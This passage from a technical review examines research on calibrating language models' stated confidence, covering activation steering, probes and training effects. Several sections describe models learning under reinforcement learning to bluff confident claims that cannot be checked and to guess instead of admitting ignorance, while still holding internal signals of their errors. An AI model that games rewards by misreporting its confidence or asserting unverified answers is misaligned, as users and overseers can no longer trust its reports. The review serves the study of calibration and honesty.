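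Whether the gentler settings improved discrimination is harder to establish, because the paper reports no AUROC. A comparison with much simpler corrections gives a partial answer. Qwen's average confidence and its ECE imply that it was right on about 17% of PopQA questions, 21% of NQOpen (questions that people typed into Google) and 62.5% of MMLU. From those figures one can calculate two benchmarks. One is a constant forecast at the model's accuracy. The other subtracts the average overconfidence from every rating, without touching the activations. The Brier scores are:

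| Qwen2.5-3B | No steering | Best steering | Constant forecast | Subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 0.430 | 0.130 | 0.141 | 0.188 |
| NQOpen | 0.485 | 0.159 | 0.165 | 0.181 |
| MMLU | 0.310 | 0.263 | 0.234 | 0.231 |

Nearly all of the improvement on the first two datasets comes from lowering average confidence. Steering beat the constant forecast by only 0.011 and 0.006, even at the best strength for each dataset, which was chosen on the same questions used for scoring. On MMLU, steering did worse than both benchmarks.

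The small margin on PopQA means the steered ratings carried some information about correctness, with a resolution of at least 0.02. They also clearly beat subtraction there, so steering did more than lower every rating by the same amount. The unsteered ratings may have been crowded near the top of the scale, and shifting the activations toward lower confidence before the model chose a number may have revealed differences hidden by the crowding. But ECE and the Brier score aren't enough to determine how much resolution the original ratings had, so it is unclear whether steering added any. Comparing AUROC before and after steering would help settle this.

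Zhao and colleagues also compared their method with Platt scaling, which fits a two-parameter curve from stated confidence to accuracy on graded answers without changing the model. Platt scaling had a lower ECE in all four comparisons, for example 0.008 against 0.020 for their method with Llama on PopQA, and 0.016 against 0.103 with Qwen on NQOpen. They present the intervention as evidence about where overconfidence arises and don't claim that it outperforms such corrections. That evidence extends to a larger model, since the same procedure cut the ECE of Qwen2.5-7B on PopQA from 0.647 to 0.068.

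A fixed steering strength does not work well as a practical correction when the questions vary. Qwen's 3-billion-parameter version was overconfident by 49 points on PopQA and by 28 on MMLU, so a user who asks both kinds of question needs a different correction for each.

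## Conditional steering: changing confidence only where a signal calls for it

The direction that controls stated confidence carries little information about correctness, so conditional steering needs a separate signal to identify likely errors. An operator who has such a signal could also show it to the user without steering the model.

### Adding doubt when a model's answers disagree

Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, steer the wording of an answer, not a numerical rating. Their signal is semantic entropy. They sample several answers to a question, group the ones that mean the same thing, and compute:

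semantic entropy = −Σ f_k ln f_k

Here f_k is the share of answers in group k. The entropy is zero if all N answers agree and ln N if they all differ, so dividing it by ln N gives a number from 0 to 1. A larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, scores how much doubt each answer's wording expresses, also from 0 to 1.

The researchers built a hedging direction from the difference in average activations between the questions that drew the most and the least hedged answers. The steering strength for each question is the gap between the two kinds of uncertainty:

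α = scaled semantic entropy − expressed doubt (or 0 if this is negative)

One of their examples is a question about the 29th largest city in England, which the model answers with "Bournemouth". Suppose six of ten samples say Bournemouth and the other four agree on another town. The entropy is 0.67, or 0.29 after scaling. If the wording expresses a doubt of 0.10, α is 0.19. The method can add hedging but never remove it, and it acts only on responses that a simple classifier, using the same two uncertainties, marks as likely errors.

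Ji and colleagues tested this on three sets of trivia questions. The average results, as percentages of all questions before and after steering, were:

| Model | Wrong and confident | Wrong but hedged | Right | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.4 → 22.3 | 0 → 3.4 | 48.5 → 46.4 | 19.1 → 27.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 46.9 → 29.1 | 0 → 6.3 | 45.3 → 43.4 | 7.8 → 21.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 48.1 → 34.6 | 0 → 8.5 | 35.7 → 34.9 | 16.2 → 22.1 |
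| Llama 3.1 70B | 29.7 → 23.5 | 0 → 3.5 | 64.1 → 62.9 | 6.1 → 10.1 |

This is far more selective than uniform steering. If steering only turned answers into refusals, and never one answer into another, Llama 3.1 8B withheld 21% of its wrong answers and 4% of its right ones. Uniform steering of Gemma 3 toward low confidence withheld 68% of wrong answers and 60% of right ones. But about two thirds of the drop in confident errors for Llama 3.1 8B came from refusals, and the rest from hedged answers.

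Some of the benefit didn't depend on the hedging direction. When the researchers pushed the same flagged responses along random directions, Llama's confident errors on TriviaQA fell from 23.3% to 20.1%, compared with 19.0% for the hedging direction. The direction mattered more on the other two datasets. On NQ-Open, random directions cut confident errors from 40.2% to 35.2%, and the hedging direction cut them to 26.2%.

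Errors in semantic entropy also cause errors in steering. When asked which horse won the 2013 Grand National, the model correctly named Auroras Encore in the printed samples, but the samples disagreed about the jockey and the winning time, which raised the entropy to 1.83. After steering, the model said it had no access to real-time data and named no horse. In another case, the model's main answer was wrong (quinoline), but all ten further samples gave the right one (quinine). Because the samples agreed, the entropy was zero, and the formula would not have added any doubt to the wrong answer.

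Ji and colleagues measure calibration by how closely expressed doubt follows semantic entropy, and report neither ECE nor a Brier score. For Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation between doubt and entropy rose from 0.34 to 0.55. Because the steering strength is computed from semantic entropy, we would expect some increase even if entropy predicted correctness poorly. The drop in confident errors is therefore better evidence that calibration improved.

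Sampling many answers to every question takes a lot of compute, so they also tried predicting both uncertainties with probes on the question's last token. The probes kept most of the benefit on NQ-Open, but reduced confident errors by only 1.0 point instead of 4.3 on TriviaQA, and by 4.0 instead of 12.1 on PopQA.

### Choosing a strength for each question

Miao and Ungar use a probe to set a target for the model's numerical rating. Their method has two stages.

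In the first, they correct the probe's estimate of the success rate using isotonic regression fitted on separate validation questions. The corrected estimate is the confidence the model should state.

The second stage finds the steering strength that will produce that confidence. They steered the model's ratings on the validation questions at strengths from −2 to +2, in steps of 0.1, and recorded the average confidence at each. A smooth curve through these points gives the strength needed for any target. In the coarser results for Mistral, for example, the average rating on MATH was 23.1% at a strength of −0.75 and 51.4% at −0.5, so a question with a target of 40% would need a strength of about −0.6. A question with a target of 90% would need a positive strength. Unlike the method of Ji and colleagues, this one can raise confidence as well as lower it.

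On MATH, the only dataset with reported results for the full method, ECE fell from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral, from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama 3.1 8B. The reductions range from 3.4-fold to 10.6-fold, although the paper's summary gives a range of four- to seven-fold.

Miao and Ungar's Brier scores look very good, at 0.021 for Mistral, but they are calculated differently from others in this literature. Miao and Ungar average 50 confidence reports for each question and compare that average with the share of 50 attempts that were correct. Scoring each report against a single outcome would add p(1 − p) for a question with success rate p. If a model solves a problem half the time and states 50%, its error on that problem is close to zero by their measure, but its ordinary Brier score is 0.25. Their 0.021 therefore can't be compared with the 0.130 that uniform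 steering achieved on PopQA.

Averaging 50 reports also hides noise that a user would face, because a user normally sees only one report. If single reports scatter around their average with a standard deviation of 15 points, the expected squared error rises by 0.0225, which would double Mistral's score.

The figures do allow a test of whether steering did more than lower confidence overall. Subtracting the same amount from every report reduces the average squared error by the square of the average overconfidence, and the average overconfidence can't exceed the ECE. This puts a limit on what a fixed subtraction could have achieved, leaving aside reports that it would push below zero:

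| Model | Squared error, unsteered | Lowest possible after a fixed subtraction | Squared error, steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.084 | 0.062 | 0.024 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.159 | 0.036 | 0.021 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.167 | 0.037 | 0.035 |

For Llama and Mistral, steering clearly adjusted confidence to suit each question. For Qwen, it may have done little more than lower confidence by about 36 points on every question. Qwen's ECE fell more than Llama's mostly because Qwen was so overconfident to begin with.

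### The same idea with prompts

Miao and Ungar also compared their method with one that needs no access to activations. Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *SteerConf*, ask a model the same question under five instructions, from "very cautious" to "very confident", and collect an answer and a confidence from each. They then multiply three numbers:

confidence = average stated confidence × agreement between answers × stability of confidence

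Agreement is the share of the five answers that match the most common one. Stability is 1 / (1 + σ/μ), where μ is the average of the five confidences and σ is their standard deviation. Suppose a model gives confidences of 50%, 70%, 90%, 95% and 100%, and four of its five answers agree. The average is 81%, agreement is 0.8 and stability is 0.81, and multiplying them gives a final confidence of about 53%. If the answer and the confidence are the same all five times, the final confidence equals the average.

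Averaged over seven datasets, this method lowered GPT-4's ECE from 0.233 to 0.162. But none of the factors can exceed 1, so the formula never gives a confidence above the average reported confidence and can't correct an average that is already too low. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, ECE on business ethics questions rose from 0.150 to 0.265.

Much of SteerConf's improvement in discrimination may come from prompting the model five times rather than from varying the instructions. When GPT-3.5 reasoned step by step on five of the datasets, its AUROC was 0.564 with one ordinary prompt, 0.730 when the researchers repeated one prompt five times and combined the results, and 0.754 with SteerConf. Varying the instructions helped Llama 3 more, with AUROCs of 0.565, 0.652 and 0.745 for the same three methods.

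In Miao and Ungar's experiment, SteerConf worsened Llama 3.1 8B's calibration, raising its ECE from 0.149 to 0.463. But they applied it to small base models, which have had no training in following instructions, while Zhou and colleagues designed and tested it on much larger chat models. The result is therefore weak evidence on whether intervening on activations works better than prompting for the models people use.

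### Withdrawing a confident "yes"

Li and colleagues simplify the confidence report to a single word, "yes" or "no". Their models solve a mathematics problem and fill in three fields with the reasoning, the answer, and whether the model is confident. Qwen3-4B wrote "yes" for 97.5% of problems, so a user could learn almost nothing from its reported confidence.

Between the answer and the "yes" or "no" come six tokens of fixed text. At one of these, a probe reads the activations in a middle layer and estimates the probability s that a confident answer is wrong. If s is below 0.5, nothing changes. Otherwise the method rescales the outputs of the attention heads in the next four layers:

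z′ = (1 + (g − 1)s) z

Here z is a head's output and g is a number learned for that head. If g is 0.2 and the probe's output is 0.9, the head's output shrinks to 28% of its normal size. The head's output stays the same if g is 1 and grows if g is above 1.

The researchers learned these numbers from 5,000 training problems, leaving the model and the probe fixed. The training objective lowers the preference for "yes" over "no" on confident wrong answers, but penalises any confident right answer that loses more than 30% of that preference. It also penalises moving g away from 1. In the table, ECE and AUROC use the probability of "yes" relative to "no" as the confidence:

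| Model and place of intervention | ECE | AUROC | Confident errors changed to "no" | Confident right answers changed to "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, none | 0.219 | 0.665 | | |
| Qwen3-4B, last token before the report | 0.117 | 0.903 | 82.2% | 10.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, the five tokens before that | 0.092 | 0.911 | 63.3% | 5.1% |
| Gemma 3 4B, none | 0.263 | 0.768 | | |
| Gemma 3 4B, last token before the report | 0.169 | 0.817 | 52.5% | 11.6% |
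| Gemma 3 4B, the five tokens before that | 0.236 | 0.821 | 9.5% | 0.7% |

Qwen's AUROC rose from 0.665 to 0.903, the clearest improvement in discrimination from any steering method covered so far. Rescaling the confidence scores without changing their order would have left AUROC unchanged.

Qwen gave nearly every answer a "yes". If it did so with near certainty, an ECE of 0.219 implies that about 22 of every 100 confident answers were wrong. After the intervention at the last token, 74 of those 100 answers would still get a "yes", and about 95% of them would be right, up from 78%. The other 26 would get a "no", though about 8 of them would be right. The intervention is worthwhile for a user who checks every "no", but a user who discards every "no" would lose one right answer in nine.

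Gemma's weaker results are consistent with its probes separating right from wrong answers less well at nearly every layer and token. The early tokens may also have had little influence because later tokens could still attend to the whole original text. When the fixed text's tokens could attend only to the answer field in the layers after the probe, the intervention on Gemma's first five tokens withdrew 40.4% of confident errors instead of 9.5%, but it also withdrew 6.1% of confident right answers.

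Li and colleagues compared their method with ordinary activation steering, which changed only 0.1% of Qwen's confident errors and 0.5% of Gemma's. This comparison is weak because they scaled the steering direction to length 1 and multiplied it by at most 8, which may have been too small to have much effect. They also didn't report what the learned head settings would do if applied to every response. Those settings came from training on right and wrong answers, so it isn't clear how much of the method's selectivity depends on using the probe to switch them on and off.

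### Correcting the answer along with the confidence

All three steering methods are meant to change how an answer is reported. Miao, Cho and Ungar (2026), in *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)*, also try to change which answer the model gives. They call this steering, but CORAL adjusts the model's answer probabilities after the model has run and doesn't edit any activations.

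For a multiple-choice question, CORAL runs the model once with each option and averages the activations over that option's tokens. A small neural network then predicts how far the model's probability for the option is from the ideal value, which is 1 for the right option and 0 for the others. CORAL shifts the predictions so that they sum to zero, adds them to the model's probabilities, replaces any negative results with zero, and rescales the results to sum to 1.

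Suppose a model gives four options probabilities of 50%, 30%, 15% and 5%, and the network's corrections are −20, +30, −5 and −5 points. The new probabilities are 30%, 60%, 10% and 0%. The model's answer changes from the first option to the second, and its confidence in the new answer is 60%.

For Mistral 7B, the results compared with ordinary prompting were as follows. The network saw no training questions from the last four datasets:

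| Dataset | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (many subjects) | 61.3% → 64.2% | 0.185 → 0.033 |
| RACE (reading comprehension) | 61.4% → 74.9% | 0.032 → 0.031 |
| CommonsenseQA | 73.7% → 74.4% | 0.150 → 0.088 |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 61.9% → 73.5% | 0.086 → 0.037 |
| HellaSwag (completing a passage) | 81.2% → 82.4% | 0.329 → 0.031 |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 50.4% → 63.2% | 0.114 → 0.107 |
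| Math-MC | 44.9% → 45.7% | 0.202 → 0.032 |

Accuracy and calibration mostly improved on different datasets. On RACE and OpenBookQA, accuracy rose by about 13 points while ECE barely changed. On MMLU, HellaSwag and Math-MC, ECE fell sharply but accuracy rose by only 1 to 3 points. Both improved a lot only on ARC-Challenge. Simply rescaling the original probabilities might have achieved much of the fall in ECE, but Miao and colleagues didn't include that baseline or report AUROC.

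Rescaling can't explain the accuracy gains, because it doesn't change which option ranks first. The activations must have contained information about the right answer that the model's own probabilities didn't reflect. When fixed vectors failed to correct medical answers, the signal that an answer was wrong didn't indicate which one was right. CORAL gets a separate reading for every option, so it can compare them, but it therefore needs a list of options, which open questions don't provide.

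The researchers also looked for individual features that carry the signal. Removing 300 sparse autoencoder features one at a time changed ECE by about 0.0001 on average, and steering with the 128 most promising features made accuracy and ECE slightly worse. The useful information seems to be spread thinly across the activations, which would favor a trained probe over a hand-picked direction.

### Why not show the probe's number?

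In conditional steering with a probe, the probe estimates the chance that an answer is right, the operator converts that estimate into a steering adjustment, and the adjustment makes the model state a confidence close to the estimate. The operator could skip the last two steps and display the estimate.

Steering the model to state the probe's estimate, rather than reporting the estimate directly, can lose information. Miao and Ungar's curve gives the strength that produces the target confidence on average, but the effect differs between questions, and individual reports vary from one run to the next. If the steered rating reflected only the probe's estimate, it could at best match it. Direct reporting is also fast. Subramani and colleagues measured 0.00007 seconds per answer for an estimate from ACUTE's random forest, against 15.75 seconds for a 30-billion-parameter model to write the answer.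 Their method can't damage the answer, because it changes nothing in the model. Anyone who can steer the model could also display the estimate, since both need access to the activations.

Steering could still add something in three ways.

One way steering could outperform the probe is by combining the probe's estimate with the model's own rating, which steering starts from and which may contain information the probe missed. But a second classifier could also take both as inputs, so steering would have to beat that classifier, not just the probe.

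Steering while the model writes could also, in principle, attach hedges to the specific claims that are doubtful. A long answer may contain one doubtful date among ten solid facts, and a single confidence score for the whole answer doesn't show that the date is the uncertain part. Ji and colleagues come closest to steering this way, but they tested only short answers, and their method sets one steering strength for the whole response.

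Most interestingly, steering might change what the model does next. Stated confidence and the decision to withhold an answer share some internal state, so shifting that state toward lower confidence might also make the model search for evidence or ask for help. Showing the probe's estimate only to the user wouldn't have this effect. But an operator can also write the estimate into the text the model is continuing, for example by filling in the confidence field, and the model can then take it into account. To be worth using, steering would have to work better than this much simpler method.

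A fair test would use one probe and one set of answers, so that accuracy stays fixed. On fresh questions, it would compare the model's own rating, the probe's recalibrated estimate, a classifier that combines the two, the steered rating, and the model's behaviour when the estimate is written into its text. Brier score and AUROC would show whether the steered rating predicts correctness better than the classifier does. Rates of searching and declining, measured separately for right and wrong answers, would show whether steering changes behaviour more usefully than inserting the estimate does.

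None of the papers discussed here makes this comparison. Miao and Ungar's results cover token probabilities, unsteered ratings, SteerConf and steered ratings, but not the recalibrated probe that sets their targets. The comparison can't be worked out from their other figures, because it depends on how widely success rates vary, which the paper doesn't report. If their probe again explained 55% of the variation in Qwen's success rates, its squared error would equal the steered model's 0.035 when success rates had a standard deviation of 28 points. Steering would have beaten the probe only if the spread was wider than that.

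Li and colleagues score their probe only on its training data, and they used those scores to choose a layer. The probe alone might therefore have done better or worse on the same problems than the AUROC of 0.903 measured after the intervention. Ji and colleagues test how well their two uncertainties predict errors, with AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.80 for Llama 3.1 8B, but they don't test whether the steered wording predicts errors any better.

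CORAL comes closest to comparing direct reporting with activation editing. It adds a probe's correction to the model's probabilities, which amounts to direct reporting. One of its baselines, Inference-Time Intervention, edits activations by adding fixed directions to selected attention heads to make a model more truthful. On MMLU with Mistral, CORAL reached an accuracy of 64.2% and an ECE of 0.033, compared with 59.0% and 0.177 for the baseline. These results favour direct correction, but the two methods used different probes, and the baseline applied the same edit to every question.

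Until someone runs the test, direct reporting is the better default for an operator who only wants users to know which answers to check. The case for steering depends on effects that a displayed number can't have, and these papers barely measure them.

### When the signal fails

The experiments cover a narrow range of models and tasks. Li and colleagues used two models of 4 billion parameters, on mathematics with a yes-or-no report. Miao and Ungar used models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics, and CORAL was tested on models in the same size range with multiple-choice questions. Only Ji and colleagues steered a larger model, a 70-billion-parameter Llama. Steering cut its confident errors by 21% in relative terms, compared with 31% for the 8-billion-parameter version. The larger model's hedging already followed its semantic entropy more closely before steering (a correlation of 0.60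 against 0.34), so there was less to correct.

New kinds of question are a greater worry, because probes often lose much of their accuracy on them. The direction for stated confidence transferred well between datasets for two of Miao and Ungar's three models, and Ji and colleagues' hedging direction worked almost as well on NQ-Open and PopQA when built from TriviaQA alone. These results show that steering still works on new questions, but neither paper moves a probe to unfamiliar data to test whether the signal still picks out the right questions to steer.

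The CORAL experiments do test this, with mixed results. CORAL's network helped on all four unfamiliar datasets. However, all four are multiple choice, and Miao and colleagues report smaller gains on tasks that need very different reasoning. A competing method in the same study estimates correctness from how easily small changes to the activations alter the answer. It improved calibration on MMLU, but on HellaSwag it raised DeepSeek 7B's ECE from 0.295 to 0.594.

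The effect of a failed signal on the user depends on the method's design. The methods of Ji and colleagues and Li and colleagues aim only to lower confidence, so a bad signal mostly leaves errors uncorrected or adds needless doubt to correct answers. Miao and Ungar's method also raises confidence. If its probe gives too high a reading on an unfamiliar question, the method will make a model that had hedged, perhaps correctly, sound sure.

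Steering also hides disagreement between the model and the probe. In the York example, a user shown both numbers would see 85% from the model and about 67% from the probe, and might check the answer because they differ. If an operator steered the model to state 67%, the user would see only that number and wouldn't know that the model had given 85% before steering, or that the new number depends on a probe trained on other questions.

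## Training that does not score stated confidence

The alternative to steering is training, but most of the training that follows pretraining has no term for the confidence a model states.

With a correctness-only reward, a model gets the same reward for an answer whether it states 60% or 99% confidence. Training can still raise or lower the stated confidence, because updates meant to improve the answers change weights that also produce the confidence. Damani and colleagues measured this drift by comparing models trained this way with models whose reward scored confidence.

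### Why guessing pays

A reward based only on correctness discourages a model from declining to answer. "I don't know" earns 0, while an answer with probability p of being right earns p on average, so even a wild guess has a higher expected reward. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) make this argument in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* about the benchmarks that developers compete on. Nine of the ten benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit, but its rubric might still rate an admission of ignorance below a fair answer containing an invented fact.

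The earlier model gets 90% of the 50 easy questions right and 50% of the 50 hard ones. It scores 70 if it answers everything and 45 if it declines the hard questions, so a developer who selects for the higher score will choose a model that guesses.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in the instructions for each question. A right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). Answering then has an expected score of:

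p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. A threshold of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1, and a threshold of 0.9 gives a penalty of 9. The formula gives 3 for a threshold of 0.75, although the paper prints 2. With a penalty of 3, the model in the example loses 20 points by answering everything and gains 30 by declining the hard half.

This rule rewards good decisions about when to answer, but the model's choice to answer shows only whether its confidence is above t. A model could follow the rule perfectly and still state 99% confidence in every answer. Using many thresholds makes the score depend on the confidence level itself. If each score is multiplied by 1 − t, a right answer scores 1 − t and a wrong one scores −t. A model with confidence q that answers whenever q is above t then scores, averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, q − q²/2 if its answer is right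 and −q²/2 if it is wrong. This equals half the difference between the correctness reward (1 if right, 0 if wrong) and the Brier score, so grading at every threshold is equivalent to grading the model's confidence directly.

Pretraining, unlike a correctness-only reward, scores probabilities, because its objective is the log score of the training text. Kalai and colleagues show why this favours a basic form of calibration. If a model gave too much total probability to the texts it considers likely, scaling that probability down would improve its score, so training should remove the excess. They also reprint OpenAI's charts showing that GPT-4's token probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated before reinforcement learning and much less so afterwards. But pretraining scores the probabilities a model gives to text, which are different from the confidence it states in its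 own answer, as in "I'm 80% sure."

### How preference training favours assertive answers

In preference training, raters choose between pairs of responses, and researchers train a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model so that its responses get higher scores from the reward model. If raters dislike hedging, or the reward model gives hedged responses lower scores, the language model learns to hedge less, whether or not its answers are correct.

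*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reported early evidence of a bias against hedging. A reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, statements with emphatic phrases 0.82, and hedged statements −1.86. Human raters were also biased against hedging, but they did not prefer certainty in general, since they chose plain text slightly more often than emphatic text.

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, made two versions of existing responses, one with a random high confidence rating (7 to 10) and one with a random low rating (0 to 3), and had reward models score both. The reward models consistently gave the high-confidence version a higher score, even for responses that people had rejected. The response was identical in both versions, so its quality can't explain the difference. Language models trained on such rewards also put most of their confidence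 ratings near the top of the scale, while the versions from before preference training used more of the scale.

They tried two repairs. One retrained the reward model to prefer high ratings on chosen responses and low ratings on rejected ones. For Llama 3 8B on GSM8K, this lowered ECE by 6.44 points compared with ordinary preference training and raised accuracy by 2.73 points. The other changed the reward directly:

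adjusted reward = r + 2(r − r̄)(s − 0.5)

Here r is the reward-model score of the response without its rating, r̄ is a running average of such scores, and s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. This adjustment also lowered calibration error, but it is linear in s, so the best report is always extreme, as with the absolute-difference score. It is 1 for a response expected to score above average and 0 for one expected to score below. The adjustment also ties confidence to what raters like, which only partly overlaps with what is true.

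Newer reward models have the same bias. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports average penalties of 9 to 31 percentage points for expressing uncertainty across five of them. Skywork-Qwen-0.6B, one of the five, scored a hedged right answer above an unhedged wrong one in only 24% to 32% of cases, depending on the dataset, so training on its scores would usually favour the confident wrong answer.

### How one algorithm spoils a proper score

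Overconfidence can appear even when the reward scores the stated probability. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained models to forecast random yes-or-no outcomes and rewarded them with the log score, which is strictly proper. They traced the resulting overconfidence to one step in a popular algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO).

GRPO samples several responses to a prompt and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. The size of each push is:

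(reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening and all the forecasts in a group are close to 70%. A forecast one point above the others gains about 0.014 in log score when the event happens and loses about 0.033 when it doesn't. Without the division, these gains and losses cancel on average, since 0.7 × 0.014 ≈ 0.3 × 0.033, so 70% is a stable forecast. But the spread of the rewards is also larger when the event doesn't happen, by the same ratio of 0.033 to 0.014. Dividing by the spread therefore makes the upward and downward pushes equally large, and because the upward push comes 70% of the time, the forecasts rise. The same argument holds as the forecasts pass 80%, 90% and 99%, so the forecast for any event more likely than not ends up near 100%.

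Bereket and Leskovec tested this in a simulation with 20 categories of question, each with its own hidden rate of "yes", and then with Qwen3-4B. The language model had to predict whether disabling a gene would strongly affect a given cell trait, and real experiments supplied the outcomes. AUROC here measures how well the forecasts separate events that happened from those that didn't:

| Algorithm | ECE, simulation | AUROC, simulation | ECE, genes | AUROC, genes |
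|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.75 | 0.292 | 0.69 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.036 | 0.72 |
| PPO, an older algorithm | 0.005 | 0.82 | 0.038 | 0.72 |

In the simulation, GRPO pushed every forecast to 1% or 99%, the lowest and highest values allowed. AUROC fell because events with chances of 55% and 95% got the same forecast. Accuracy barely changed in either experiment, so a team that tracked only accuracy would have missed the problem. Removing the division fixed the problem.

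In these experiments, all the forecasts in a group were about the same outcome. When a model rates its own answers, some in a group can be right and others wrong, so the pushes no longer balance in this simple way. The fault should return on questions where every response gives the same answer.

### When training ends in bluffing

Training can also reward a claim that nobody can check. If a model says a program has a bug and supplies an input that triggers it, a test can confirm the claim, but passing a few tests doesn't prove that a program is correct. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) studied how this imbalance affects models trained with reinforcement learning, mainly using small logic puzzles as a stand-in for code.

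Each puzzle gives some facts, some rules for deriving new facts, and a goal. The model answers DERIVABLE with a proof, or UNDERIVABLE with a list of everything that can be derived. A program checks the proof or the list. The reward is:

- 1 for DERIVABLE with a valid proof
- b for DERIVABLE without one
- r for UNDERIVABLE with a correct list
- 0 for UNDERIVABLE with a faulty list

On an underivable puzzle, answering DERIVABLE is a bluff that always earns a reward of b. The true answer earns r only if the model also gets the list right, which it does with probability p, so the true answer earns a higher average reward when pr/b is above 1. The main model, a version of Qwen2.5-3B, started with p = 0.77, so with b at 0.6 the true answer does better once r exceeds about 0.78.

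That comparison predicted most of the results. Bottman and Oblomkov tested it in seven conditions, covering the puzzles, Python programs and school mathematics. They define collapse as at most 20% honest answers, and no run with pr/b above 1 ended in collapse. For the main model, every run at 0.80 collapsed. In all four runs at 0.95, honest answers on underivable puzzles first fell to 6–48%, then recovered to 68–85%.

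The recovery happened because training also improved the lists. In the runs at 0.95, p rose from 0.77 to about 0.87, which lifted the current ratio above 1 before honest attempts disappeared. A control replaced the checker with a lottery that rewarded UNDERIVABLE at random, at the model's initial success rate, so that better lists earned no extra reward. All nine lottery runs below the threshold collapsed, while five of the nine matching runs with a checker survived and two more were undecided.

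Rewarding one set of answers also changed the models' claims about another. As the model learned to answer DERIVABLE on derivable puzzles, it began to give that answer on underivable ones too, and even runs just above the threshold dipped before recovering. Rewarding the checkable answer too heavily had the opposite effect. At a ratio of 3, the share of correct programs that two code models called correct fell from 80% to 45% for one and from 74% to 52% for the other.

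Their experiment on school mathematics bears on Kalai and colleagues' proposal. A 1.5-billion-parameter model, which started out right about 70% of the time, scored 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a penalty for an error. The ratios they report correspond to penalties of about 3 and 9, the values for confidence thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9. The model kept answering under the smaller penalty but ended up answering at most 3% of problems under the larger one. Some problems were presumably easy enough to be worth answering even with the larger penalty, but training responded to the model's average success rate before the model had learned to identify them. A grading rule that is right for a model that knows its chances on each problem can therefore teach a model that judges them less well to decline everything.

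Bottman and Oblomkov suggest starting with a large reward for honest attempts and reducing it once the success rate has risen. On harder puzzles, models trained this way ended up 78% to 82% honest, compared with 20% to 47% for models trained with the smaller reward from the start.

### What probes still detected after the collapse

A model that answers DERIVABLE to everything might have lost the ability to tell the puzzles apart, or it might still tell them apart and answer the same way regardless. To find out, Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a linear probe before reinforcement learning, reading the activations at the end of the prompt, and applied it unchanged to the trained models. They also fitted a new probe to each trained model. These are some of the results for the main model:

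| pr/b and reward | Honest answers on underivable puzzles | Old probe, AUROC | Old probe, accuracy at its original cutoff | New probe, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40, checker | 0% | 0.916 | 50.8% | 97.5% |
| 0.80, checker | 0% | 0.976 | 64.2% | 97.5% |
| 0.95, lottery | 0% | 0.981 | 59.6% | 98.8% |
| 0.95, checker | 85% | 0.999 | 95.0% | 98.3% |
| 1.07, checker | 94% | 1.000 | 95.8% | 98.8% |

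In all ten collapsed runs of this model, the old probe still ranked derivable puzzles above underivable ones, with AUROCs from 0.92 to 0.99. But its cutoff no longer separated the two groups. The scores of underivable puzzles had risen, so the probe now labelled 55% to 98% of them derivable. This resembles the uniform shift in the earlier example.

The probe was built to detect whether a puzzle is derivable. Because the collapsed models always answered DERIVABLE, they were right exactly when the puzzle was derivable, so the probe also predicted whether they would be right. These models therefore contained an excellent internal signal of their own errors, but training had broken the link between that signal and their output.

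The probe might never have read derivability. Before reinforcement learning, the model answered nearly all underivable puzzles correctly, so a probe could have learned to read the model's upcoming answer instead. The rise in scores after the collapse fits that explanation. But the collapsed models gave the same answer to nearly every puzzle, so a probe that still ranks the puzzles must be picking up a difference that the final answers no longer show. That difference might be a weaker leaning toward DERIVABLE on the underivable puzzles, in which case the probabilities of the two answer words would also rank the puzzles and no probe would be necessary.

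Other findings also suggest that training weakens the link between a model's internal uncertainty signal and its output more than it erases the signal. A single rescaling largely repaired the token probabilities that preference training had distorted in Kadavath and colleagues' model. Bottman and Oblomkov also cite work in which supervised fine-tuning damaged a model's use of "I don't know" while probes could still separate answerable questions from unanswerable ones. The puzzles are an easy case, though, because the researchers had fine-tuned the model to distinguish them, and the original probe was 99% accurate. On harder puzzles, where the probe's accuracy started at 90%, its AUROC in the collapsed runs was between 0.90 and 0.95. A faint signal about an obscure fact might not survive as well.

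An operator who uses a probe's score as a target for stated confidence should therefore recalibrate the probe after any further training. With the old cutoff, conditional steering would have raised the confidence of many of the bluffs. A modest set of graded answers should be enough to recalibrate it, since training preserved the probe's ranking.

### Rewards from the model's own activations

If training can leave an internal signal intact, developers can also use that signal as the reward. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma 3 12B this way to reduce false claims in long answers. Checking such claims with a stronger model and web search is expensive, so they did it only once, for a training set, and trained probes to predict the verdicts.

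As the model writes, one probe finds factual claims and a second estimates the probability that each is false. When that probability is high enough, the model gets the claim back in a separate prompt and chooses to maintain, retract or correct it. Two more probes score its reply, one for retractions and one for corrections. During reinforcement learning, the reward was the relevant probe's score multiplied by ratings of whether the reply was readable and on topic. The researchers also pushed the mix of replies toward 60% corrections and 40% retractions, since retracting is easier to learn.

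The full system produced 58% fewer false claims than the original model. Of those 58 points:

- 10 came from the trained model making fewer false claims in the first place
- 35 came from inserting its retractions and corrections into the answer as it was being written, which made the rest of the answer more accurate
- 13 came from the retractions and corrections fixing the claims they addressed

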